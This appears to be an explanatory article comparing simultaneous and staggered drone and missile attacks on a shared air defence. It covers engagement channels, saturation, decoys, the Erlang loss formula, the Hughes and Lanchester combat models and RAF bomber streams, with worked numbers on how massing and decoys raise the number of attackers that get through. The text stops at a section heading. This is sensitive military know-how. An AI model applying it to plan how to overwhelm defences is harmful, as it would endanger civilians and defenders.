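# Simultaneous or staggered attack: how many autonomous weapons fare against a shared defence

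## What is being compared, and when timing makes no difference

An attacker with a fixed number of drones or missiles must decide when each one arrives. Twenty drones can reach a defended city within the same few minutes, one at a time over a night, or in small groups over several months. The choice may change how many get through, even if the drones, the city and the defence stay the same. Throughout the Cold War, navies feared that anti-ship missiles would arrive all at once. Now that long-range drones are cheap, the question of timing comes up almost daily. Between 22 and 28 November 2026, Russia launched more than 1,900 of them at Ukraine, according to the General Staff figures in UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*.

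An agent here is one attacking unit, such as a drone, a missile, or a program inside a computer network, that carries out its task with little or no human control after launch. A shared defence is one set of sensors, weapons and operators that must deal with all the attackers. Timing can matter because the defence is shared. If every agent met a separate guard with separate ammunition, what happened to one would hardly affect the next.

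In a simultaneous attack, the agents reach the defence so close together that it cannot finish with one before the next arrives. In a staggered attack, the agents, or small groups of them, arrive far enough apart for the defence to deal with each in turn. Many real attacks mix the two. Kyiv Post describes Russian raids in which groups of several dozen drones flew one after another against a single target. Each group is a wave, a set of agents that arrive together as part of a longer attack.

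Simultaneous and staggered attacks are positions on a scale measured in engagement windows. An engagement window is the time between an attacker coming within reach of the defence and reaching the target. In an invented example with a ten-minute window, if twenty agents arrive within one minute, all twenty are within reach almost at once. If one arrives every two minutes, the defence faces about five at a time. If one arrives every half-hour, it never faces more than one, and it has twenty idle minutes in between. Whether the middle case counts as simultaneous depends on how fast the defence works. A crew can keep up with an arrival every two minutes if it needs one minute per agent, but not if it needs three.

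So clock time alone does little to determine whether an attack counts as simultaneous. Faster agents shrink the defender's window to respond. Kateryna Bondar, a drone analyst quoted in NDTV's *600 Km Per Hour Drones Launched In Waves*, points out that against jet-powered drones the defender must detect, identify, decide and launch in a fraction of the time that older models allowed. Drones launched together may also arrive at different times. Colonel Pavlenko, a Ukrainian electronic-warfare officer, told Janes that Russia tries to launch hundreds of drones at the same moment, but that after 200 kilometres of flight they reach the area spread out, which gives the defence time to react. For software agents, distance does not matter, and the window runs from the first action a defender could notice to the moment of harm.

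### Mass, simultaneity and swarming

Journalists often call any attack with many drones a "swarm". The word then covers three properties that can occur separately. Mass refers to how many drones attack, simultaneity to how close together they arrive, and swarming to whether they exchange information and adjust to one another during the attack.

On the night of 5 January 2018, thirteen home-made drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria, and some Western outlets called it the first swarm attack. Air & Space Magazine's *When is a Drone Swarm Not a Swarm?* rejected that label in favour of "loose formation". Iran's raid on Israel in June 2025 was much larger, with over 100 drones on a 1,700-kilometre flight. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* explains that crews loaded the route into each drone before launch and the drones could not change course in response to events. The same article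 describes trials in 2021 in which the US Air Force dropped four small bombs that communicated to decide which would hit which target. Although there were only four, these bombs adjusted to one another. A drone light show uses many drones with exact timing, but all their movements are scripted.

Specialists disagree about whether a true swarm has ever been used in combat. Zachary Kallenborn, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, dates the first case to May 2021, when Israel fought Hamas using drones that communicated and made collective decisions, though he concedes that little is known about it. Bates and Quick (2025) report in *Drones Aren’t Swarming Yet* that they have seen no evidence of true swarming anywhere, only "robotic maneuver en masse". They set a high bar for a true swarm, and Bates runs a company that licenses the kind of software they say one needs. Robert Tollast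 takes a position between these two in RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*. He writes that live-fire trials have shown swarms "to an extent", but that nobody has used them on a meaningful scale in Ukraine and that current technology has one operator directing many machines.

Definitions of a swarm differ partly because they serve different purposes. Haider and Schmidt (2022), in *Defining the Swarm*, note that a defender who sees a group of drones move in concert cannot tell whether they are using collective intelligence or are controlled in some other way. They therefore propose that NATO define a swarm by its visible coordinated behaviour. That definition suits a radar crew, but the stricter meaning, which requires collective intelligence, is more useful for questions of timing, because a good plan made beforehand can look like coordination until something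 goes wrong. If the defence shoots down all five pre-programmed drones assigned to one target, the other fifteen still fly to their own targets, whereas a swarm could reassign some of them.

By the stricter meaning, the large raids of recent years have mostly been masses of pre-programmed weapons, though the weapons are becoming less pre-programmed. *From Shahed to Geran*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, traces this change in the Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed attack drone. The earliest Gerans followed fixed routes and had no link to an operator. From the summer of 2025 Russia fitted some with mesh radios, which turn each drone into a relay for its neighbours, and by early 2026 Gerans of every series took part in the network.

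That network mainly carries a human operator's commands and the video needed to give them. Kyiv Independent's *'Very difficult to defeat'* quotes a RAND researcher who compares the arrangement to a bucket brigade. In Fakty ICTV's *РФ оснащує Shahed новим обладнанням і модернізує Герань-5* (2026), Ukrainian Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat also describes operators steering drones in real time from Russian territory. Such drones are networked, but they do not adjust to one another, and while someone is steering them they are only marginally agents in the sense defined above. It is also unclear how much of a large raid is controlled this way. *Networking the Shahed*, in the analyst's newsletter Luftlage, lists obstacles to running hundreds of drones like this, including the bandwidth lost at each relay and the limit on how many nodes anyone can manage at once.

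TASS's *Russian AI-assisted Geran UAV swarms manage to overload Ukrainian air defenses* reports a contrary claim from the Russian Defence Ministry's journal. According to the journal, autonomous groups of 20 to 30 Gerans divided the roles of scout, decoy and striker among themselves in February 2026 and overloaded the defences by 300 to 400 per cent. TASS does not explain what the percentage measures, and the ministry has a strong incentive to promote its weapons. There is better evidence for a more limited form of coordination. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites Ukrainian examinations of captured V2U drones, which carried no equipment for operator control and appeared to coordinate in groups using visual markings.

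### What counts as success

"More effective" has at least five meanings here, and a schedule that is best by one of them can be poor by another.

The simplest measure is the chance of at least one leaker, meaning an agent that gets through the defence. This is the right measure when a single leaker decides the matter, as with a nuclear warhead. A second measure is the expected number of leakers, the average over many repetitions of the same attack. Two schedules can have the same expected number of leakers but very different chances of getting at least one through. For example, a schedule that always produces exactly two leakers has the same average as one that produces ten on one occasion in five and none on the other four. The first always gets something through, while the second usually gets nothing through but is the only one that can destroy a target requiring ten agents.

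Defence planners face the same ambiguity. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, lists three aims a missile defence might have: to block an attack completely, to reduce it by some percentage, or to save a given share of the targets. The official American requirement at the time was 95 per cent confidence of destroying 95 per cent of the incoming warheads. For an attack of twenty warheads, Wilkening interprets this as a 95 per cent chance that no more than one gets through. By his figure, a defence that just meets this standard has only a 67 per cent chance of stopping all twenty (a direct calculation gives about 69).

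It also matters whether a comparison uses the share of weapons that get through or the number. Tollast mentions evidence that Russian salvos (groups fired together) of hundreds of drones are less efficient than smaller ones when planners lack good mission software. A less efficient salvo can still get more drones through. With invented numbers, if 8 per cent of 300 drones get through, that is 24 drones, while 12 per cent of 50 is six.

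Total damage is a third measure, and it may not be proportional to the number of leakers. A second hit on a wrecked transformer adds little damage. Ten fires in one night may do more harm than the same number spread over ten weeks, because the same fire brigade must deal with all of them that night.

Attacks can also be compared by what they cost each side. Scientific American puts a Shahed at $20,000 to $50,000, against more than $1 million for a missile of similar range, and Luftlage cites a later Ukrainian estimate of about $70,000 for the Geran-2. A drone that draws a million-dollar interceptor (any munition used up in stopping an attacker) has arguably paid for itself even if it never reaches a target. If one of the $1,400 to $3,000 interceptor drones that Bondar describes brings it down instead, it is a clear loss for the attacker.

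Political effect is the hardest to measure. NDTV reports that Russia's newest jet drones are meant to overwhelm the defence, drain its interceptors and dent Ukraine's resolve. One timetable may not serve all three aims. A single huge attack makes headlines abroad, while sirens every night for a month wear people down at home, and it is unclear which matters more to a government deciding whether to negotiate.

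### The independent baseline

In one case, timing has no effect on how many agents get through. Every argument for massing agents or spreading them out over time amounts to a claim that real conditions differ from that case.

Suppose each of n agents gets through with probability q, independently of the others. All n fail with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − q)^n. The expected number that get through is nq. For twenty agents with a one-in-ten chance each, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent, and an average of two get through.

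These formulas do not include time. If the twenty are sent as four waves of five, each wave fails entirely with probability (0.9)^5, or 0.59, and all four fail with probability (0.59)^4, which is again 0.12. The full distribution of outcomes is also unchanged: no leakers 12 per cent of the time, one leaker 27 per cent, two 29, three 19, and four or more 13. Timing could not affect the number of leakers, though it could still affect the damage, as with the fire brigade, or the politics.

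Wilkening's model has this form, seen from the defender's side. If the defence stops each warhead with probability K, it stops all W of them with probability K^W. In one of his examples, the defence must have an even chance of letting no missiles through to allied cities over an entire war, against an arsenal of 50 to 200. For 100 missiles, K would have to be about 99.3 per cent. The model gives the same result whether the enemy fires all 100 in an afternoon or over a year.

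The expected number of leakers is nq even when the agents' fates are linked, provided that each agent still has probability q of getting through. The formula for the chance of at least one leaker also requires independence. Timing can therefore matter by changing q, or by leaving q unchanged but making the agents tend to succeed or fail together. The second effect makes both very good and very bad results for the attacker more common.

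The General Staff counted about 83 per cent of the drones in that November week as shot down or jammed, an interception rate that suggests a q of about 0.17. By its count, the defence stopped 77.4 per cent of the 1,126 jet-powered drones and 91 per cent of the rest. The baseline allows for such differences, since one multiplies the separate chances of failure and adds the separate q's. The figures are only a rough guide to q, because they come from the defender and include decoys, and because a drone that the defence missed did not necessarily hit anything. With nearly 2,000 drones a week, the chance of at least one leaker is practically 1 on any schedule, so that measure cannot be used to compare schedules.

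The same report allows a crude test. On the night after that week, Ukraine stopped 101 of 140 drones, 93 of them jet-powered. At the week's rates for each type, about 25 should have got past, but 39 did. If the drones' fates were independent and the rates constant, at least that many would get past on fewer than one night in a hundred. This hints that q varies, but one night proves little, and weather or the choice of targets might explain the result as easily as timing.

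Four things could change each agent's chance of getting through, or link the agents' outcomes, in ways that depend on timing. Agents that arrive together may saturate the defence's limited capacity for tracking and fire control, as Wilkening himself notes. Interceptors are also limited, and one used on an early agent is unavailable for a later one unless resupply keeps pace. Surprise favours the first attack, and the interval before the next gives both sides time to learn from it. Finally, agents can share a cause of failure. Ukraine's interception rate against Gerans rose from 77 per cent in February 2024 to 97 per cent in May, and according to CSIS, a Russian technical report attributed the high rate that spring to an antenna flaw.

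## Limited capacity: how simultaneous arrival overloads a defence

A defence that can stop any one of forty drones may be unable to stop all forty if they arrive in the same minute. Each interception takes time and ties up equipment, and the defence can run short of both.

### One engagement, step by step

Stopping an attacker takes six steps. A sensor detects it. The crew or their computer then tracks it, joining successive sightings into a path to predict where it will be next. They identify it as hostile, since radar also picks up airliners, birds and friendly drones. They assign a weapon to it and fire. Finally, they assess the result to decide whether to fire again. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, combines the early steps in the term "seen target", meaning one that a force has detected and tracked and can usefully shoot at.

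These steps differ in capacity. A radar may track hundreds of objects while the battery beside it can shoot at only a few. An engagement channel is the part of a defence that can handle one target at a time, such as a gun and its crew, or a radar that must stay pointed at a target until the missile it guides arrives. The channel is busy from when someone assigns it a target until the crew has assessed the shot, including the interceptor's flight time.

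Attackers queue at the slowest step of the defence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the radar can detect 100 objects a minute, the operators can identify 30 and the weapons can engage 16. The queue forms at the weapons. Adding weapons shortens it until they can engage 30 objects a minute. After that, the queue forms at the operators, and any further weapons go unused.

Attackers in this queue keep moving towards the target while they wait, and those still waiting when the engagement window closes get through. A defence is saturated when more attackers arrive within the window than it can engage. The idea is older than drones. The RAF's bomber streams over Germany were meant to saturate the night fighters.

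### Forty attackers, three timetables

A hypothetical defence has four channels. Each engagement occupies a channel for 15 seconds, and attackers spend 60 seconds within reach, so each channel can complete four engagements, for a total of 16. Each engagement succeeds with probability 0.8.

If forty attackers arrive together, the defence engages 16 and stops 12.8 of them on average. About 27 get through, including 24 that the defence never engaged. If the same forty arrive in two waves of 20, far enough apart for every channel to come free, the defence can engage 16 in each wave. It stops an average of 12.8 per wave, so 7.2 get through each time, or about 14 in all.

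When the attackers come in four waves of ten, the defence can fire once at each attacker, check the result and fire again only at the survivors, a tactic known as shoot-look-shoot. In each wave, the first ten shots leave two survivors on average, and the defence has six engagements left to use on them. If every survivor gets one more shot, an average of 0.4 attackers get through per wave, or 1.6 in all. If the crews keep firing at survivors until the minute is up, the total falls to about 0.2.

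If the defence had fired only once at each attacker, the four waves would have produced eight leakers. So most of the improvement, the drop from 27 leakers to 8, comes from having time to shoot at every attacker, and the rest comes from second shots. The weapons on both sides are the same in every case, but in terms of the independent baseline, each attacker's chance of getting through is 0.68 when all forty arrive together, 0.36 in two waves and 0.04 in four.

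If the forty weapons attack in four waves and each has a 0.04 chance of getting through, the probability that at least one does is still about 80 per cent. An attacker who needs only one hit therefore loses much less by spreading the attack out than the averages suggest.

Massing starts to help the attackers when a wave has more than 16 of them, the most the defence can engage. Each attacker beyond that adds one leaker on average, because the defence has no engagements left for it.

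### Decoys

A decoy is a cheap object that looks like a real attacker to the defence's sensors. It takes up a place in the queue without doing any damage. In the same invented case, 20 armed drones arriving at once would produce about seven leakers. If 20 decoys that the crew cannot tell from the armed drones arrive with them, on average half of the 16 engagements go to decoys. The defence then stops only 6.4 armed drones, and 13.6 get through. Twenty more armed drones would have added 20 leakers, so in this case a decoy adds about a third as many leakers as an armed drone.

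If checking whether an object is armed occupies a channel, the check helps only if it takes less than 7.5 seconds. Shooting at everything takes 15 seconds per object. Checking first reduces the average shooting time to 7.5 seconds, since only half of the objects are armed, but adds the time of the check. A longer check therefore leaves the defence worse off than shooting at everything. A better radar or a separate identification team can avoid this by checking objects without occupying a channel.

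Decoys matter much less to a defence with spare capacity. Against four waves of five armed drones and five decoys each, it can still take a second shot at every survivor, and fewer than one armed drone gets through on average. The decoys may still deplete interceptors that the defence cannot easily replace, even though they don't exceed its capacity.

### A steady stream

Many attacks arrive as neither one mass nor tidy waves, but as a stream in which the gaps vary at random. Agner Krarup Erlang, a Danish mathematician, solved the equivalent problem for telephone exchanges early in the twentieth century. He wanted to know what share of callers would find every line busy. For attackers and engagement channels his loss formula is:

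P = (E^m / m!) / (1 + E + E²/2! + … + E^m/m!)

P is the share of attackers that find every channel busy, and m is the number of channels. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24. E is the offered load, the average number of arrivals per minute multiplied by the minutes each engagement takes. It equals the average number of channels that would be busy if the defence had unlimited channels. Each term in the denominator is proportional to the share of the time that a given number of channels, from none to m, is busy. The formula gives the share of the time that all m are busy.

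With four channels and a load of 2, the numerator is 16/24, or 0.67, and the denominator is 7, so about 10 per cent of attackers arrive when all four channels are busy. With a load of 8, the figure is 57 per cent. If an engagement takes 15 seconds, those loads correspond to 8 and 32 arrivals a minute.

At a load of 4, 16 attackers arrive each minute, exactly as many as the defence can engage, yet the formula gives a loss of 31 per cent. If they arrived exactly 3.75 seconds apart, the defence would miss none of them. With random gaps, some attackers arrive close together and overload the defence, as a small simultaneous attack would. At other times channels are idle, and that unused capacity cannot be saved for later.

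Erlang's loss formula, however, underestimates an air defence, because it assumes that callers who find every line busy hang up for good. An attacker that finds every channel busy stays in range until it arrives at the target. In the invented case, a channel can become free up to 45 seconds later and still have time for a full engagement. At a load of 2, that is enough for the defence to engage almost every attacker. At a load of 8, it makes little difference, because the four channels can serve at most half of the arrivals. The formula is therefore fairly accurate for a heavy overload but not for a light attack.

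### Hughes's salvo model and the cost of splitting

Naval officers reached a simpler description of saturation by thinking about missiles fired at ships. Wayne Hughes, a retired US Navy captain, developed a model in which two fleets exchange salvos, and Hughes (1995), in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, gave it its standard published form. The loss that fleet A inflicts on fleet B with one salvo is:

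ΔB = (αA − b3·B) / b1

Each of the A attacking ships fires α well-aimed missiles, so the salvo contains αA. Each of the B defending ships can destroy b3 well-aimed missiles, so the fleet can stop at most b3·B. Subtracting b3·B from αA gives the number of hits, and dividing that by b1, the number of hits needed to put one ship out of action, gives the number of ships lost, ΔB. If the result is negative, the defence had spare capacity and the loss is zero. If it is greater than B, the attacker used more missiles than it needed.

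Hughes subtracts the number of missiles the defence can stop from the number of well-aimed missiles. This assumes that the defence stops every well-aimed missile up to its limit and none beyond it, so a salvo just below the limit does no damage.

Splitting an attack into separate salvos reduces the total number of hits because the defence can use its full capacity against each one. Suppose the attacker has S well-aimed missiles and the defence can stop up to D in each salvo, recovering fully before the next. If the attacker divides the missiles into k equal salvos, each scores S/k − D hits, or none if that is negative, so the total is max(0, S − kD). With S = 60 and D = 20, one salvo scores 40 hits, two score 20 in total and three score none.

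In *Distributed Maritime Operations*, Cowden describes six ships with eight missiles each attacking six identical ships. Each defending ship can defeat six missiles, and 2.64 hits put it out of action. If the attackers fire together, they send 48 missiles against a capacity of 36, and the 12 that get through put 4.55 ships out of action. If they attack in two halves, one after the other, the defenders can stop all 24 missiles each time, so the fleet uses all 48 missiles and does no damage.

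Cowden's case also shows how sensitive results are near the limit of the defence's capacity. If each defending ship could decoy one more missile, improving interception by a sixth, the number getting through would fall from 12 to 6 and the damage would halve. An attacker who slightly underestimates the defence's capacity can therefore waste a salvo.

Massing helps only up to a point. Suppose ten hits are enough to destroy the target in the S = 60 example. A single salvo of 60 destroys it but wastes 30 hits, while a salvo of 30 also destroys it and leaves 30 missiles for other targets.

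### Lanchester's square law

People sometimes cite an older mathematical argument for concentration, the "N-square law", as if it also covered drone raids. The British engineer F. W. Lanchester included the law in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), a collection of his articles. Major-General David Henderson, then in charge of British military aeronautics, welcomed it in his preface as proof of something great commanders had only dimly perceived. J. V. Chase, a US Navy lieutenant, had derived an equivalent result in 1902, but the Navy kept his paper classified until 1972.

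The law describes two forces that shoot at each other continuously. Each side suffers losses at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still shooting. If the two sides are equally skilled, dA/dt = −rB and dB/dt = −rA, where A and B are the sizes of the forces and r is the rate at which one shooter knocks out enemies. The difference A² − B² therefore stays constant throughout the fight, so a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers.

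Airminded's *The air strategist as business guru* (2006) illustrates this with an army of 500 that is evenly matched against another 500 but beats two armies of 250 if it fights them one after the other. It has about 433 men left after the first fight, the square root of 500² − 250², and about 354 after the second. Armies that fight hand to hand don't gain this advantage, because men in the rear cannot reach the enemy.

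The larger army gains because, during the battle, it kills enemies who would otherwise keep shooting. It then loses men more slowly, and this advantage builds up only if there are many small exchanges of fire. Hughes retells a calculation by Bradley Fiske, another American naval officer, in which a force of 1,000 fights one of 500 and each salvo destroys enemy strength equal to a tenth of the firing side's remaining strength. The larger force finishes with 841, close to the 866 it would have under continuous fire.

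The square law breaks down when a single salvo is powerful enough to decide the battle. In Hughes's example, three aircraft carriers fight two, and each carrier's aircraft can put one enemy carrier out of action. If both sides launch before either is hit, the larger side destroys both enemy carriers but loses two of its own. Under the square law it would lose only about three-quarters of one. Its losses are higher because the weaker side launches its whole attack before being hit. Galvin, a US Navy lieutenant writing in the Naval Institute's *Proceedings* in 1991, also dates the breakdown of the square law at sea to the arrival of carrier air power.

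Another reason the law fits a drone raid badly is that drones aimed at a power station do not shoot at the air defences, so sending more of them together does not reduce the defenders' fire. They are closer to what Hughes calls "expendable shots" than to Lanchester's soldiers. Massing them works because they arrive faster than the defence can shoot, and it would work even if the defence never suffered a loss. Numbers still matter a great deal in the salvo model. Hughes finds that ships with twice the striking power, defensive power and staying power of their opponents only break even when outnumbered two to one.

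The evidence for the square law is poor even in combat between aircraft, where each side does shoot at the other. In *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat*, Horwood, MacKay and Price (2014) used data from several air campaigns and found that air combat is asymmetric between attack and defence and does not follow a square law. They argue that the doctrine of concentration has obscured this asymmetry from theorists of air power.

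### What chance does to the threshold

In Hughes's model, if a defence can stop 20 missiles, an attack with 20 produces no hits and an attack with 21 produces one. Real defences are less exact because missiles malfunction, interceptors miss and operators make mistakes. *A Stochastic Salvo Model for Naval Surface Combat* (Armstrong, 2005) therefore replaces the fixed numbers with random ones. Each offensive missile has some probability of working, each defensive missile has some probability of intercepting, and the damage from each hit varies.

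One of Armstrong's examples pits two identical fleets of six ships against each other. On average, each ship sends four good missiles, can stop two, and can take two hits. Hughes's equation gives 12 hits on each side, enough to put all 12 ships out of action. In the random version, each fleet has a 54 per cent chance of losing everything, a 45 per cent chance of keeping some of its ships and a 1 per cent chance of suffering no loss. The average number of survivors is 0.88 ships, close to the zero from Hughes's equation, but the outcomes vary widely.

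The effect on the threshold is clearer in another of his examples, with more heavily armed ships. In the fixed model, two sides with six ships each always destroy each other, and a side that brings a seventh always wins. With chance included, the seventh ship raises that side's probability of winning from 19 per cent to 67 per cent but no longer guarantees victory.

Armstrong (2006), in *Effective Attacks in the Salvo Combat Model*, plots the same change as a curve. For a single ship that stops three missiles and takes three hits to put out of action, the fixed model gives zero damage up to three well-aimed missiles, a straight-line rise from three to six, and no further increase after that. When the model includes chance, the line becomes an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, is steepest where the attack destroys half of the target on average, and then flattens out. Small salvos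 now do some damage, and large ones are no longer sure to succeed. Armstrong also shows that variation in offensive firepower raises the expected damage for attacks below the halfway point and lowers it for attacks above it.

Splitting an attack into several salvos therefore reduces the number of hits by a little less than Hughes's equation implies, particularly when each salvo is close in size to the defence's capacity. Suppose the defence in the 60-missile example can stop 20 missiles on average, but its capacity varies from salvo to salvo with a standard deviation of 4. One salvo of 60 still scores about 40 hits, and two salvos of 30 still score about 20 between them. Three salvos of 20 now score about five hits instead of none, because the defence's capacity falls below its average about half the time. Their chance of scoring at least one hit is better than four in five. The single salvo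 still scores far more hits on average, but it is only slightly more likely to score at least one.

Armstrong's model also simplifies, spreading incoming missiles evenly across the targets and approximating losses with a normal distribution, which he concedes may not suit every case.

### Testing the assumptions

Massing does better in all these calculations because the defence can remove at most a fixed number of attackers. If it removed a fixed share of whatever arrived, timing would not matter, as in the independent baseline. Real defences do some of each. Guns and interceptors have a limited number of channels, whereas jamming can affect many attackers together. Galvin argues that jamming and chaff are harder to saturate than guns and missiles, and he adds them to the salvo model as a fixed chance of defeating each missile that the other defences let through.

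That does not necessarily make splitting more attractive. Hughes distinguishes measures that divert missiles before the guns engage from those that act afterwards. Suppose the guns can stop 20 missiles per salvo and jamming defeats half of the missiles it acts on. If jamming acts on those the guns have missed, firing all 60 missiles in one salvo scores 20 hits, splitting them into two salvos scores 10 in total, and three salvos score none. If jamming acts first, only 30 missiles reach the guns. One salvo then scores 10 hits, while two salvos score none because only 15 missiles from each reach the guns. So although jamming cannot be saturated in this example, it makes massing more important when it comes first. Ukraine's published counts combine drones shot down with drones jammed, so it is hard to tell from them how much of the defence a larger raid could saturate.

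Historical evidence only weakly supports the subtraction. According to Hughes, a model without a separate term for defence reproduces the four big carrier battles of 1942, in which one air group put roughly one enemy carrier out of action. For the Battle of the Marianas in June 1944, the only carrier battle of that year, he needed to subtract the defence because American fighters and anti-aircraft guns had become too strong to leave out. This shows that a strong defence belongs in the equation, but one battle cannot show that the defence stops a fixed number of attackers rather than a fixed share.

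Hughes also describes a thesis by Thomas Beall, who compared simple gunfire and salvo models with 14 battles from the two world wars. The models fitted well when Beall supplied what had actually happened, such as which ships fired, for how long and how accurately. Hughes concludes that without that knowledge, no model, however complex, could have predicted the results. The salvo equation is therefore useful for seeing how capacity and timing interact, but not for forecasting how many drones will get through in a future attack.

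The hypothetical case with four channels assumed perfect allocation, meaning that no two crews wasted shots on the same target while others went free. This assumption matters more than it may seem. Suppose instead that each shot goes to a randomly chosen member of the wave, including those another crew has already brought down.

| Forty attackers arrive as | Leakers with good allocation | Leakers with random allocation |
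|---|---|---|
| One group of 40 | 27 | 29 |
| Two waves of 20 | 14 | 21 |
| Four waves of 10 | 1.6 | 10.5 |

Poor allocation of shots hardly hurts a saturated defence, because almost any shot is aimed at a target that nobody else has engaged. Against the small waves, poor allocation lets more than six times as many weapons through. Much of what a defence gains from a staggered attack therefore depends on each crew knowing what the others are doing. A badly coordinated defence performs poorly however the attack is timed, so the attacker has less to gain by massing weapons against it.

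Attackers waste shots as well. Jeffrey Cares, another of Hughes's students, compared the salvo model with 275 battles in a naval war game. The results differed mainly because ships fired at the same targets, hits fell unevenly, and salvos were larger than necessary. Both the model and the game are simulations, so the comparison is weak evidence of how large the waste would be at sea, but it does suggest that a real salvo will contain fewer useful missiles than αA.

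Attackers also differ from one another. If five of the forty carry large warheads and the crew can recognise them, it can engage those five first, with two shots each if need be, and on average only 0.2 of them will get through. If the crew cannot recognise them, each has the same 0.68 chance of getting through as the rest, and on average 3.4 will. A mixed attack can therefore be easier or harder to handle than a uniform one, depending on how well the crew identifies the weapons under pressure.

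The formula for splitting depends most heavily on the assumption that the defence recovers fully between salvos. Cowden notes that crews can often reload short-range defences before another salvo arrives, which supports the assumption for at least part of a ship's protection. The assumption fails if earlier salvos damage the defence. Suppose the capacity of 20 belongs to ten ships that stop two missiles each, and that four hits put one ship out of action. A single salvo of 60 scores 40 hits and puts all ten out. With two salvos of 30, the first scores ten hits and removes 2.5 ships, so the second meets a capacity of only 15 and scores 15. The total is 25 hits, more than the 20 scored under full recovery but still well short of 40. Three salvos of 20 still score no hits, because the defence stops each salvo completely and keeps its full capacity for the next.

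Splitting the attack makes no difference if the defence runs out of interceptors and cannot replace them between salvos. If it has only enough to stop 20 missiles, 40 out of 60 get through whether they arrive in one salvo, two or three. Splitting reduces the number that get through only to the extent that the defence can recover between salvos.

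## Night bombers over Germany and suicide aircraft off Okinawa

In the Second World War, two air forces changed the timing of their attacks mid-campaign. Britain's Bomber Command at first sent its night bombers across Germany singly, then from 1942 grouped them into a dense stream. Japan's suicide pilots attacked the American fleet in small groups off the Philippines, then in raids of up to 355 aircraft off Okinawa. Military analysts counted the results in both cases, though other conditions changed along with the timing.

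### The radar line and the bomber stream

Until 1942, British crews largely chose their own routes and times, and a raid of 100 aircraft could take four hours, which gave the German defence time to deal with them individually. A line of radar zones, or boxes, ran across the approaches to Germany. In each box, one radar followed a bomber and another followed a German night fighter, while a controller on the ground guided the fighter towards the bomber until the fighter's crew could see it. Each box was therefore a single engagement channel that could handle about six interceptions an hour, or one every ten minutes.

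Bomber Command first used the bomber stream against Cologne on 30–31 May 1942. All the bombers followed the same route to a timetable, so they crossed only a few boxes and got through them quickly. The table shows the effect on one box if a whole raid passed through it at the rate at which it passed over the target.

| Raid | Bombers | Duration | Bombers per hour | Possible interceptions per 100 bombers |
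|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical early raid | 100 | 4 hours | 25 | 24 |
| Lübeck, March 1942 | 234 | 2 hours | 117 | 5 |
| Cologne, May 1942 | about 1,000 | 90 minutes | 667 | 0.9 |

The table understates the difference because the scattered bombers of an early raid gave boxes all along the line targets to intercept, while a bomber stream left most of them with none.

Before the Cologne raid, the scientists of Bomber Command's Operational Research Section had recommended concentrating the bombers. The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) describes how the scientists compared losses on similar raids against similar targets in similar weather, and found strong signs that concentration saved aircraft. They advised sending at least 50 bombers an hour over the target on dark nights and 80 when the moon was high. Headquarters gave the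 order "with some trepidation". At Cologne the rate was more than eight times the higher figure.

According to the same history, all three of the thousand-bomber raids of May and June 1942 had lower loss rates than past experience of those targets suggested. The scientists later found that losses fell as concentration rose, especially on moonless nights. This fits the limited-capacity explanation, since fighter crews most needed a controller when they could not see far.

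The actual loss rate fell much less than the table might suggest. Bomber Command lost 12 of the 234 aircraft sent to Lübeck, about 5 per cent, and 41 of the 1,047 sent to Cologne, about 4 per cent. Chance could explain that difference, and the two cities had different defences. The boxes also caused only some of the losses. Bomber Command later estimated that 22 of the 41 aircraft were lost over or near Cologne, 16 of them to anti-aircraft guns, and that fighters in the boxes along the way shot down most of the other 19.

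It also calculated loss rates of 4.8, 4.1 and 1.9 per cent for the three successive waves at Cologne. If the waves were equally dense, the defences' limited capacity alone would not explain the decline. Bomber Command assumed that the bombing and smoke had progressively overwhelmed the defences. If so, the first wave helped the later ones by both weakening the defences and keeping them busy.

### Collisions against interceptions

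A thousand unlit aircraft in one stream could also hit one another. Before the Cologne raid, Bomber Command's commander asked the scientists how often this would happen at 1,000 aircraft an hour. They estimated no more than one collision an hour, and about five cases of a falling bomb hitting an aircraft below.

To estimate collisions, they started from a known number of earlier raids with no recorded collision and scaled up by the square of the concentration, because doubling the number of aircraft per hour doubles both the number that might collide and the number of neighbours each might hit. A study after the raid attributed one loss to a collision, although Bomber Command later estimated two.

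The choice of concentration then becomes a trade-off between two risks. Let c be the number of bombers arriving per hour. Collisions per hour grow with c², but a raid of a given size lasts for a time proportional to 1/c, so each bomber's risk of collision grows in proportion to c. If the defence can shoot down only a fixed number per hour, each bomber's risk from the defence falls in proportion to 1/c. The total risk to a bomber is therefore:

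L = ac + b/c

Here a and b are constants that set the size of the two risks. L is lowest when the two terms are equal, so closing up reduces total losses as long as collisions destroy fewer aircraft than the defence does. In an invented example, collisions destroy 0.2 per cent of the force and fighters destroy 3 per cent. Doubling the concentration changes these losses to 0.4 and 1.5 per cent, so the total falls from 3.2 to 1.9 per cent. Total losses would be lowest, at about 1.5 per cent, at nearly four times the original concentration.

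The scientists' estimates for real raids also favoured flying closer together. They put collision losses at no more than 0.2 per cent of sorties (single flights by one aircraft) and losses to falling bombs at no more than 0.1 per cent. But the collision figure was uncertain, according to the Air Ministry history. Crews rarely saw enough to report a collision reliably, and the theoretical rate depended on small deviations from course that the scientists could only guess.

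Better evidence came in the autumn of 1944, when large bomber streams began to fly over territory captured by the Allies. A report covering April 1944 to January 1945 concluded that collision losses had never exceeded 0.25 per cent of sorties. The scientists still judged night fighters the greater danger and advised against thinning the stream.

The risk of collision can also outweigh the risk from the defence. Before the Normandy landings in June 1944, the scientists warned that collision risks for the glider force might be very severe. The aircraft towing the gliders flew with their navigation lights on, giving up some concealment to avoid one another.

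### Fighters inside the stream

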